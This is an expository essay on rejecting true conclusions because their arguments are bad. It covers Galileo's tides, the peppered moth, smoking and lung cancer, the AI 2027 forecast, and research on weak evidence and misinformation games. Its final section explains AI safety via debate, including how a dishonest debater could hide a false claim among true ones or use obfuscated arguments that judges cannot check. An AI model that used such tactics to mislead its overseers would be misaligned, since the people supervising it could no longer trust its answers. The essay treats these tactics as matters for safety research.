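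The chief objection was that this mechanism should produce one high tide a day, when there are roughly two. Galileo answered that the length, depth and orientation of a basin, the shape of its coasts and the wind all affect what happens in a particular place. A correspondent in Madrid had told him in 1630 that some places do have a single daily tide, but he left this out of the book. The timing was a further difficulty. High tide comes about 50 minutes later each day, as the Moon does, and Max Planck Society's *Defeated by the tides* reports that Galileo found no conclusive explanation for the delay. His manuscripts contain an attempt to calculate the period of the tides by comparing the sea to a pendulum, which came to nothing. (Scholars still dispute how the theory was supposed to work, and *Re-examining Galileo's Theory of Tides* warns that historians have often presented a caricature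 of it.)

Readers soon doubted the tidal theory, but it is hard to show that this doubt led them to reject the Earth's motion. The Church had declared against Copernicus on scriptural grounds in 1616, and many astronomers had other reasons for preferring a stationary Earth. Galileo's book is therefore a good example of a bad argument for a true conclusion, but it may not show anyone committing the fallacy fallacy.

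Astronomical observations available in 1632 did not settle the matter either. Galileo had shown with his telescope that Venus circles the Sun. But as the Vatican Observatory points out, Venus also circles the Sun in Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles a stationary Earth. If the Earth moved, the stars should have appeared to shift during the year, but nobody could see a shift. Copernicus had said the stars were too far away for it to be visible. So even without Galileo's argument from the tides, there were grounds for rejecting Ptolemy's older system, in which Venus does not circle the Sun, but no decisive observation for choosing between Copernicus and Brahe.

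In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the tides by the gravity of the Moon and the Sun. The decisive observations of the Earth's motion came later, and none relied on Galileo's argument from the tides. By 1729 James Bradley had found that stars trace small yearly loops, displaced by up to about 20 seconds of arc, because the Earth's velocity changes the direction from which their light seems to arrive. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the shift that Copernicus had thought too small to see, which for one nearby star was about a third of a second of arc, or one ten-thousandth of a degree. In 1851 Léon Foucault demonstrated the Earth's daily rotation with a pendulum.

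### The peppered moth

The peppered moth has a pale speckled form and a dark, or melanic, form. Dark moths became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the trees, and they have declined rapidly since 1970. The standard explanation is that birds eat whichever moths stand out against the bark. Bernard Kettlewell tested this in the 1950s by releasing marked moths in woodland and recapturing the survivors. Moths that contrasted with their background survived less often.

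Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, list critics' objections to such experiments. Researchers often put moths on tree trunks, which may not be where moths normally rest. They released far more moths than would naturally live in one place, which could have attracted birds. Some of the moths came from distant places or had grown up in captivity. Many later experiments used dead moths pinned to the tree. Michael Majerus, who worked on the species himself, discussed many of these problems in a 1998 book. Jerry Coyne, who reviewed the book in *Nature* that year, stated some of them more forcefully.

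Critics drew different conclusions. Some biologists thought that migration, or physiological differences between the forms, explained a substantial part of the change. Opponents of evolution used the criticisms to attack both the bird explanation and evolution. In 2002 the journalist Judith Hooper accused Kettlewell of fraud and suggested that bats might be responsible instead of birds. Cook and colleagues call the fraud charge groundless.

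The criticisms weakened the claim that birds had caused the change much more than the broader claim that natural selection had. Dark moths had risen and fallen in step with industry in Britain and elsewhere, and that evidence did not depend on the tree-trunk experiments. A physiological advantage for one form would also still be natural selection. Cage experiments independently supported the role of birds by showing that they attack badly matched moths more often. But several of the field experiments had the same flaw of placing moths unnaturally on tree trunks, so in 1998 they could not be counted as separate confirmations. It was reasonable at the time to conclude that selection was well supported and that birds were the likely agent, with less confidence than the textbooks expressed.

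Majerus then redid the work without the faults. While climbing trees to set up his main experiment in a one-hectare garden near Cambridge, he recorded where 135 wild moths were resting. He found 52% on branches, 35% on trunks and 13% under or among twigs, so trunks were a more natural resting place than critics had supposed. For the main experiment, he fitted twelve netting sleeves around randomly chosen branches each night and put one moth in each. Before dawn he removed the sleeves and noted where the moths had settled. He counted any moth missing four hours after sunrise as eaten, because the moths rarely fly by day. Over six years he released 4,864 local moths, at low density and with the two forms in roughly the proportions found locally.

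| | Released | Eaten | Share eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale | 4,522 | 963 | 21% |
| Dark | 342 | 100 | 29% |

Majerus died in 2009 before publishing these results, and Cook and colleagues analysed them from the slides of a talk he had given. Allowing for differences between years, they estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). Moths live for several days, and after only two, the dark form's relative survival would be 0.91², or 83%, a loss of 17%. The dark form's observed decline required a loss of about 10–20% per generation, so predation by birds could account for all of it. In a separate test with bats, Majerus found no significant difference between the forms.

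Some doubts remain about the details. Majerus saw birds take only about a quarter of the missing moths, and in 2006 the dark moths did slightly better than the pale ones (6 of 34 eaten, against 145 of 774). His experiment in one unpolluted garden directly tested the recent decline of dark moths, but not their rise in sooty woods a century earlier. Cook and colleagues also rely on the earlier evidence when they call it virtually impossible to escape the conclusion that birds were the major cause.

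### Smoking and lung cancer

In early studies of smoking, researchers asked people who already had lung cancer about their habits and compared their answers with other people's. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that only 2 of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals were non-smokers, against 27 of 649 men with other diseases. Many researchers inferred that smoking was a cause of lung cancer.

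Comparing groups does not by itself establish that smoking causes lung cancer. Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, agreed that all such studies implicated smoking, but thought there was a serious objection to the groups they used for comparison. In the late 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher pointed out that correlation does not prove causation and proposed that an inherited constitution might instead incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer.

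Fisher's proposal undercuts the inference from the correlation, but it is not evidence that cigarettes are harmless. Someone with the supposed constitution might still be safer without them. Some critics went on to deny the conclusion. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, reviewed a book by P. R. J. Burch, who claimed to have demonstrated that smoking was not the main cause of lung cancer. By then Burch was arguing against the majority view, and he had his own analysis as well as the weakness of the early studies to support him, though Peto was not persuaded.

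Evidence that did not depend on the hospital comparisons already existed when Fisher wrote. Researchers had begun to follow large groups of smokers and non-smokers over time, so they no longer had to choose a comparison group after the disease appeared. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* also recounts that lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, during the same half-century in which smoking spread. A population's inherited constitution cannot change that fast. The article adds that this crude evidence from time trends was what led researchers to reject Fisher's hypothesis. The trends alone would have been weak evidence, because many other things changed in those decades and doctors had become better at diagnosing the disease. Together with the individual studies, they filled the gap that Fisher had found.

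In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence established smoking as a cause of cancer beyond a reasonable doubt. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1959 review in which Jerome Cornfield and five other leading epidemiologists and statisticians answered the critics in detail. They admitted that there was more to learn, but denied that scientists must wait for all possible evidence before judging what they have.

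Cornfield also worked out what an alternative explanation would have to look like. Suppose smoking does nothing, and a hidden trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. Let p₁ be the share of smokers with the trait and p₀ the share of non-smokers. The risk among smokers, divided by the risk among non-smokers, is then

(1 + p₁(r − 1)) / (1 + p₀(r − 1)).

If the trait is more common among smokers, this is always less than p₁/p₀, however large r is. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the trait would have to be more than nine times as common among them. If 10% of non-smokers had it, over 90% of smokers would need it, and with r = 100 the figure would be 98%. If 12% of non-smokers had it, more than 100% of smokers would need it, which is impossible. The objection that "correlation is not causation" applies equally to weak and overwhelming correlations. Cornfield's reasoning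 turns it into a definite requirement, and nobody had found a trait that met it, though the reasoning does not prove that no such trait exists.

The most direct test of Fisher's idea came much later. Identical twins have the same inherited constitution, so his hypothesis predicts that a twin who smokes is no more likely to get lung cancer than one who does not. A study published in 1996 found more lung cancer in the twins who smoked. Even without this evidence, the best-supported explanation in 1959 was that smoking caused lung cancer, although the first argument for it had been open to a fair objection.

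### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply during 2027. They argued that 2027 was a plausible year for such events, though the scenario was not any author's median forecast. A supporting model estimated when AI could replace the best programmers. One of its main inputs was the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured in human working time.

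titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the model in June. titotal, a computational physicist who describes the model as only about 300 lines of code, objected in particular to the assumption that time horizons might grow *superexponentially*, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A simplified version shows what is odd about such a curve. Suppose the first doubling takes seven months, roughly the rate that the research group METR had estimated for 2019 to 2025, and each later one takes 10% less time. Infinitely many doublings then take

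7 + 6.3 + 5.67 + … = 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite in under six years whether it starts at an hour or a second. A forecaster would need a strong reason to use a curve like that, and the critique found none.

Progress is still fast without the acceleration. Going from one-hour tasks to 128-hour tasks, or about three weeks of work, takes seven doublings, which would take about 37 months with the acceleration and 49 without it. In this example, the flaw makes the forecast about a year too early, which matters a great deal to a claim about 2027 but much less to the claim that progress will be fast.

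titotal's own conclusion was mainly about how people used the model: they should not base life decisions on it. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and had already released an updated version, although titotal thought most of the objections still stood. They defended publishing the model as the least bad one available, partly because it let others see their reasoning and criticise it. Outside readers were divided too. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted the critique and defended using such models anyway; its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in his own runs. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

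One forecaster who had commented on a draft of the critique had made a partly independent estimate from METR's measurements, with a median of 2030 and a probability of less than 10% for 2027. He thought far fewer of titotal's objections applied to his method, though some still did. But both forecasts relied on the same measurements, so both are weakened if performance on METR's tasks is a poor guide to real work.

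In early 2026 the *AI 2027* team graded their own predictions for 2025. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Although this was a self-assessment, comparing predictions with events does not depend on the disputed curve. The results were evidence against the scenario's exact dates but in favour of rapid progress. They provided little evidence about whether the curve was right, because in the simplified version above, the accelerating and steady curves differ by only about 5% after twelve months.

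The critique was therefore a good reason to put less weight on 2027, but not to expect slow progress. As of October 2026, the verdict on the conclusion is still "undetermined".

### What the cases share

In the four older cases, the critics had found a real flaw and were right to object. Further evidence or a better argument settled each question, and could have settled it the other way. Majerus could have found that birds ate both forms equally, and Moore could have found a map that needed five colours. It was therefore reasonable for a judge to say "undetermined" in 1632 or 1890. But in 1959 the same answer would have ignored most of what researchers already knew about smoking.

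These cases were chosen because their conclusions turned out to be well supported, so they are not evidence that badly argued conclusions are usually true. Even if only one failed argument in a thousand had a true conclusion, it would still be possible to find four such cases in the history of science.

Some flawed proofs in Brent's collection of mathematical errors had conclusions that remained unproved or were false. In 1943 Hans Rademacher submitted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and withdrew it after Carl Siegel found a flaw. As of 2021, Brent knew of no correct proof. He also examined a published theorem by Vassilev-Missana that equates two expressions involving primes. He calculated both sides for one value and got 1.2158542 and 1.2230397, so both the theorem and its proof were wrong.

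Brent's list can't be used to estimate a rate either, because he chose errors that were well known or instructive. The rate would also depend on whether we counted proofs or theorems. Fermat's last theorem and the four colour theorem each attracted many failed proofs, so counting every proof would make true conclusions look far more common than counting each theorem once. A fair estimate would require sampling arguments when critics found the flaws, before anyone knew whether the conclusions were true, and then following up every one. Even then, the estimate would apply only to similar claims, since mathematicians mostly try to prove things they already have some reason to believe, while a neighbour with a theory about a poisoned well may have no such reason.

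## How human readers move from a bad argument to a rejected conclusion

Galileo's readers had other reasons to doubt that the Earth moves, so it is hard to show that any of them rejected the idea because he had argued badly for it. An experimenter can test for this effect more clearly by giving one group a claim with a poor argument and another group the claim alone. If the first group believes the claim less, the poor argument caused the difference.

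### Weak reasons that lower belief

In 2011 the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman reported five experiments and named their result the *weak evidence effect*. In one question, described by Brown University (2011), where they worked, participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions. They then estimated how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Participants who also read that the Senate had passed a bill giving buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates, although people who saw only the sentence about the credit judged that it favoured the outcome.

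*The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes one of two experiments that involved money, in which 98 people took part about a month before the 2010 congressional elections. Some read that the *Denver Post* had endorsed Ryan Frazier, a Republican in a close race in Colorado. Participants then chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. To maximise their average payoff, they should have bet if they thought a Republican win was more than one-third likely, and one candidate's endorsement could hardly make it less likely. Yet those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to bet. The Republicans won the House, so a weak reason to believe a true prediction had moved people away from it.

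The original paper's abstract, reproduced in the discussion thread *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, proposes that people focus on the weak cause in front of them and neglect other causes. Someone who reads only the question about cars may think of fuel prices or better batteries. Someone who has just read about the tax credit may instead ask whether $250 would persuade a fifth of drivers, decide that it wouldn't, and overlook those other causes.

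This is close to the fallacy fallacy, but the participants had not found a fault in anyone's reasoning, and they lowered an estimate rather than declaring the claim false. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that all five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgments, though he expected the effect to extend to slower decisions too. Sloman thought a political speaker could use the effect to undermine an opposing position by drawing attention to its weakest argument. The speaker would only have to repeat that argument, whereas Schopenhauer's debater had to refute the faulty proof.

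It can also be reasonable to lower one's belief after hearing a weak argument. Several commenters in the thread objected that people usually offer the best evidence they have, so weak evidence suggests that nothing stronger exists. Fernbach and his co-authors thought their second experiment had ruled out this explanation of their results. But it fits the results of Barnett and colleagues' stick game, where weak evidence backfired only among the 67% of players who expected to see the strongest evidence first.

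A simple calculation shows why their inference was reasonable. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any length from one to nine inches. A contestant wants the judge to think his five sticks average more than five inches, and he shows one that is six inches long. If he picked it at random, the other four should average five inches, so all five should average 5.2, which supports his claim. If he picked his longest stick, the other four lie between one and six inches and should average 3.5, so all five should average 4.0, which counts against it.

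Both explanations may be right, and Barnett and colleagues say that theirs does not conflict with the earlier one. In Fernbach's other betting experiment, people predicted whether milk would spoil, and some of them learned that the fridge had lost power for 30 minutes. That experiment had no advocate who might be holding back better evidence, so neglect of other causes seems the more likely explanation there. But when a contestant with a known interest makes a poor argument, people who become less confident in his conclusion may be reasoning well.

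Courts have a practical interest in the effect because forensic experts often describe their evidence in words. Kristy Martire and colleagues gave 404 people a summary of a burglary trial that included expert testimony. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review that Martire co-wrote, report how often people treated weak support for one side as support for the other:

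| How the expert expressed the strength of the evidence | Participants showing the effect |
|---|---|
| A phrase such as "weak or limited support" | 64% |
| A mark on a line | 38% |
| The phrase, with the full scale of phrases and numbers | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

Much of the effect therefore came from the wording. Some readers may have taken "weak support for the claim that he did it" to mean "he probably didn't do it". They would then have mistaken a judgment about the argument for a judgment about the conclusion, which is closer to the fallacy fallacy than anything in the car example. But the word "weak" can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment by Martire's group, weak support backfired when it favored the prosecution's hypothesis but not when it favored the opposite one.

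### The Owl of Minerva

If the word "weak" can turn people against a conclusion, the word "fallacy" might do so more easily, and teachers of critical thinking use it often. Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse treat this as a case of the Owl of Minerva problem, named after Hegel's remark that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, flies only at dusk, after the day's events. As Aberdein explains it, the problem is that people's theories about their own reasoning change how they reason, sometimes for the worse. Students who learn the names of fallacies, for example, can use them to dismiss good arguments.

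Aikin holds that only someone who has the concept of a fallacy can commit the fallacy fallacy. If this means that nobody else makes the underlying mistake, it seems too strong, because a child who has never heard the word can still decide that a story is untrue because the reason given for it is silly. But having the concept makes the mistake easier to commit and gives it an air of expertise. Edward Damer calls the people most prone to this "fallacy mongers", who know a little about fallacies, become obsessed with finding them in what others say, and alienate the people they criticize.

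David Godden adds that the misuse can be accidental or deliberate. More practice might help a student who mislabels an argument by accident, but it will not help someone who knows that the label settles nothing and uses it to win.

Textbooks may contribute to the problem. In *The Authority of the Fallacies Approach to Argument Evaluation*, Hundleby (2010) examined thirty of them and criticised two common kinds of exercise. In the first, every argument is mistaken, so students only have to choose the right label and never have to decide whether an argument is bad. In the second, some arguments may be acceptable, but the book never discusses the acceptable counterparts of the fallacies it lists, such as a reasonable appeal to fear in a discussion of safety. Students therefore get little help in deciding that an argument is good. Hundleby studied the books and not their readers, so this is a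 plausible cause of overdiagnosis rather than evidence that it occurs.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A test that contains only bad arguments can't distinguish a careful student from one who calls everything a fallacy. The same problem arises in research on misinformation, where psychologists separate *discrimination* (how well people tell true items from false ones) from *response bias* (their overall tendency to answer "true" or "false", regardless of which is correct).

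Suppose a reader believes 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones. The table gives two invented results of training her, with her percentage of correct answers for two different mixtures of headlines:

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Correct if 1 in 4 headlines is true | Correct if 9 in 10 are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Better discrimination | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
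| More suspicion | 50% | 10% | 80% | 54% |

Suppose training makes a reader more suspicious of all headlines, so she believes 10% of false ones instead of 20% but also rejects more true ones. A researcher who looked only at false headlines would prefer this training. If three-quarters of the test items were false, the reader's total score would not reveal the problem either. It would appear only when she went back to reading mostly true news.

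Let H be the share of true headlines she believes and F the share of false ones. One measure of discrimination is the area under a curve that plots H against F, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. With a single yes-or-no answer for each headline, the area is (1 + H − F)/2, which gives 0.7 before training, 0.8 after the useful training, and 0.7 again after the training that made her suspicious. Researchers who collect ratings on a scale treat each point in turn as the boundary between "true" and "false", which gives them more points on the curve. A common measure of response bias is

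B = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF].

The score runs from −1 for someone who calls everything true to +1 for someone who calls everything false. This reader scores 0 before training and after the useful training, but 0.8 after the other training.

Much of the evidence concerns *Bad News*, a free browser game that over a million people have played. Players pose as producers of misinformation and learn six techniques, including discrediting opponents, using emotional language and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers call this *inoculation* because a weak dose of manipulation is supposed to protect players against stronger ones. In *Good News about Bad News* (2020), Basol and colleagues compared the game with Tetris and found that playing *Bad News* lowered ratings of false tweets by 0.60 standard deviations. However, the test contained 18 false tweets and only three true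 ones.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with eight true tweets and 24 false ones. Four teams of undergraduates ran it separately, with 353 students in all. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets again fell (d = 0.58), but belief in true tweets fell almost as much (d = 0.51). The players became more suspicious without becoming measurably better at telling the two apart. The discrimination scores after the games were about eight times more probable if *Bad News* had no effect on discrimination than if it had one. In one of the four replications, belief fell more for false tweets than for true ones, but the difference was only just significant.

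Also in 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed all the available data on the game, separating discrimination from response bias. With two exceptions, they found that players became more suspicious but no better at discriminating. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, give reasons to distrust both exceptions. In the first study, of more than 14,000 players, the researchers had invented the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported. Players already rated the true ones close to the top of the scale before the game, so the ratings could not accurately measure the game's effect. In the second, 1,002 people in India improved their discrimination considerably (d = 0.45), but everyone saw the two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, and the second set may simply have been easier.

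To check this, Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 people of Indian nationality and reversed the order of the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discrimination (d = 0.04), which weakens the best evidence that the game works. They also found no significant change in response bias (d = 0.10), so the most recent of these trials does not support the idea that the game always makes people more suspicious. However, the measurements were coarse because each test had only two true headlines.

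The choice of headlines matters in other trials too. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (2022) tested 968 players before and after the game, swapping two sets of headlines between the tests. Ratings of the false headlines dropped for one set (d = 0.20) but did not change significantly for the other (d = 0.03).

Some kinds of training do better. Seabrooke and colleagues summarise an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people. Those who did exercises with feedback as well as playing the game got very slightly better at telling true from false (d = 0.06), and they shifted less towards answering "false" than people who only played (d = 0.16 against 0.35). *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023) reports an exploratory analysis in which an inoculation focused on accuracy slightly improved detection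 of false statements that favoured delaying climate action (d = 0.11). Judgments of true statements stayed about the same. The inoculation did not help with false statements on the other side of the issue, so it seems to have taught people to recognise one kind of falsehood.

None of these trials tested the fallacy fallacy directly. The participants judged headlines and short posts, most of which contained little argument. A player who disbelieved a true tweet may have noticed its emotional language and concluded that the claim was false, which would be very like the fallacy fallacy. Or the game may have made her distrust everything on the screen. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by attaching a manipulative argument to some true claims and no argument to others, then checking whether training lowered belief mainly in the claims with the argument. The trials of the game compared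 true posts with false ones instead.

### Keeping a belief after its support has gone

People also make the opposite error of holding on to a conclusion after its support has failed. Psychologists call one form of this the *continued influence effect*. In a typical experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report says a cupboard contained cans of paint, and a later one corrects this, saying the cupboard was empty. Many readers who remember the correction still mention the paint when asked what caused the smoke. The effect is usually weaker if the correction supplies another cause, such as petrol-soaked rags found elsewhere in the building.

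How much a correction lowers belief can also depend on where it appears. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* reports that people's belief in a published finding averaged 73.6 before they were told that an attempt to repeat the study had failed. Belief then fell by 20.9 points if the failed replication had appeared in the same journal as the original, but by only 8.7 if it had appeared in a lower-ranked one. After participants read details of both studies' methods and results, belief fell by a further 10.9 points in the same-journal group and 14.2 in the lower-ranked group. The lower-ranked group had therefore kept some confidence that they gave up once they knew what each study had done.

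It is harder to say whether they still believed the finding too strongly at the end. A failed replication is evidence against a finding, so it was reasonable for them to believe it less, but one failure does not show that the finding is false. Unlike the cupboard report, the original result had not been withdrawn. The experiment is better evidence of how people weigh a correction's source than of the continued influence effect.

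Whether people believe too little or too much may depend partly on whether they are predicting an event or explaining one. Fernbach's participants were predicting an outcome, and the weak cause they had just read about kept them from thinking of stronger ones. Readers of the fire reports have to explain something that has already happened, and the paint is the only explanation they have. Both groups stay with the cause they have heard about, so the first underestimates the outcome's likelihood and the second overrates the discredited explanation. People also judge arguments more leniently when they already accept the conclusion.

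If this is right, asking people what else could bring about the outcome, or what else could have caused the smoke, might reduce both errors. A general warning to be suspicious probably would not, because while it might persuade readers to give up the paint, it would also make them doubt true claims they had good reason to believe.

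## Judging debates: the better argued side and the right answer

A reader who rejects one argument for a claim can look for others, but a debate judge usually has to pick a winner from what the two sides said. In competitive debating, the judge decides only which side argued better. Some AI researchers want to use debates between models to find the correct answer to a question, so the side the judge picks also has to be the one with the correct answer.

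### What competitive judges decide

The World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC) puts two teams of two speakers on each side of a motion. Teams learn the motion and their side 15 minutes before the debate, so they may have to defend something they don't believe. According to WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), a team wins by being persuasive about what its side has to prove. Judges imagine themselves as an "ordinary intelligent voter" who follows the news, has no specialist knowledge or settled view of the motion, and does not fall for fallacies. They rank the four teams from first to fourth and may not declare a draw. These rules go back to an edition for the 2015 championship, and WUDC overhauled the manual in 2021 and last updated it for 2026, so details may have changed.

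An argument that is not wildly implausible counts for its team unless an opponent rebuts it. If every opponent ignores it, it keeps its original strength, even if the debate has moved on. If nobody rebuts a seriously implausible argument, judges may give it little weight but can't disregard it. An unanswered argument with a gap is often more persuasive than one that opponents have thoroughly rebutted. But judges must not fill the gap themselves or supply a rebuttal that no speaker made.

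The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), whose debates have two teams instead of four, applies the same rule. WSDC's *Judge Training* gives the example of a team that claims the UK produced a million electric cars last year. The other team does not challenge the figure, but the judge, an expert, knows the real number is 39,000. The judge must still let the claim stand, so a team can win with a premise the judge knows is false.

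These rules do protect a team from losing everything because of one bad argument. WUDC recognises no "automatic fourths", because another team could always make the same mistake and do something worse as well. Judges must consider everything each team contributed. If a team makes two arguments that contradict each other, it can't get credit for both, but the judge may disregard only one or treat both as weakened. The manual also warns against "penalty judging", in which a judge looks for reasons to exclude a team's arguments.

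Even so, a win does not mean the judges found the motion true. At WUDC, one team arguing for the motion can come first while the other team on its side comes last, so the ranking does not show which side prevailed. World Schools judges choose between the two sides, but under a National Speech & Debate Association briefing for them, the Opposition need only cast more than reasonable doubt on the Proposition's case. It may do so by rebuttal alone, though the briefing describes this as a poor strategy. An Opposition that wins this way may have given no reason to think the motion false. This does little harm at a tournament, because governments do not set policy by the results of school debates.

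### Debate between AI models

The result of a debate matters more when debate is used to supervise AI systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, usually in defence of rival answers to a question. A human then judges which model gave the most true and useful information, and the winner's answer is accepted. In training, the winner also receives a reward, so the models learn to argue in ways that win.

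Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who reads one proposed proof can settle questions in the class NP, whose answers have short proofs that are quick to check. If both debaters play optimally, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. In a first experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that was given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

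The analogy assumes optimal play, and without it the debater with the correct answer can lose. Suppose the question is whether 10,403 is a prime number. It isn't, because 101 × 103 = 10,403.

1. One model defends "not prime" and the other defends "prime".
2. The first model argues that 7 × 1,486 = 10,403, so the number is not prime.
3. Its opponent replies that 7 × 1,486 is 10,402, so the argument fails.
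4. The judge does the multiplication and finds that the opponent is right.
5. The judge has to choose a winner, and the only claim that anyone has checked counted against "not prime". The judge chooses the opponent.
6. "Prime" becomes the accepted answer. In training, the model that defended it also receives the reward.

The opponent said nothing false about the multiplication, but gave no reason to think 10,403 is prime. Removing the bad argument should have left the judge undecided. Because the judge had to choose, the loss of one argument counted as a refutation of the answer, which is the fallacy fallacy.

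The designers nevertheless want one exposed flaw to decide the debate, because otherwise a dishonest debater could hide a false statement among many true ones. Suppose a model arguing that 10,403 is prime lists the 26 primes up to 101 and asserts that none of them divides it. (If 10,403 is not prime, it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 102.) Of these 26 assertions, 25 are true, so the dishonest side would win if the judge weighed the true assertions against the false one. The judge would need up to 26 divisions to check them all, but the opponent only has to point out that 101 × 103 = 10,403, which the judge can check with one multiplication.

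In a longer dispute, each reply singles out one part of the previous statement, until the models disagree about a claim the judge can easily check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this as zooming in. The judge never examines the rest of the argument, so the method works only if whoever loses the last small dispute also loses the whole debate.

The fallacy fallacy would be valid reasoning if debaters with true conclusions always gave sound arguments for them, and the designers of debate try to train models to do this. A model that loses whenever its opponent exposes a flaw should learn to avoid flawed arguments, and a model defending "not prime" has a flawless argument available. If the models have learned this well enough, a flawed argument is evidence that the debater had no better one.

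*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) states a version of this as a game. One player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its side, and the other's is one minus that probability. When a kind of question has a suitable debate protocol, the player with the correct answer has a strategy that it can carry out in limited computing time and that gives it the higher expected payoff whatever its opponent does.

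This result shows that a good strategy exists, but a particular model may not have learned it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) also points out that a model assigned the true answer may not believe it, and an opponent that believes the false answer may argue just as effectively. The paper found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, so a true answer could get the worse defence only because of how the experimenter assigned the sides.

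### When nobody can find the flaw

A skilled and honest debater can also lose if it knows that the opposing argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. For example, a debate might be about whether a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, but the judge might not be able to follow them. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, but finding it would require factoring the number, which neither debater has the computing power to do. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

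The judge has no good rule for such cases. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody has exposed a flaw will accept that the number is prime, but one who rejects a long argument whenever the opponent insists it has a flaw somewhere will also reject true answers that need long arguments.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate* as a partial solution. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true, so it no longer has to identify the false one. The prover then has to say which claim's probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

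In the example, the estimator can give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't show that any of these estimates is wrong. But even when each of a thousand claims is 99.9% probable, it may be unlikely that all of them are true. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. So the estimator can resist the argument without factoring the number.

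Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent if the arguments are *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the verdict on the main one. The list of 1,000 ranges is not stable, because lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point destroys the case. So the protocol doesn't help a true answer if the only arguments for it are this fragile.

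### How often judges get it right

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge questions it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges in that setting. That same year, Kenton and colleagues removed the hidden text and found that judges who read debates did not consistently outperform judges who answered the question without help.

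More recent experiments have measured judges' beliefs both before and after the debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Accuracy changed little with consultancy, falling from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote one true and one false statement for each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short turns. The 507 human judges were divided among several procedures and chose a statement before and after the exchange. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Language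 models served as judges in other runs.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, COVID-19 claims | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, unfamiliar topics | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, unfamiliar topics | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, unfamiliar topics | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, unfamiliar topics | 72.3% | 47.5% |

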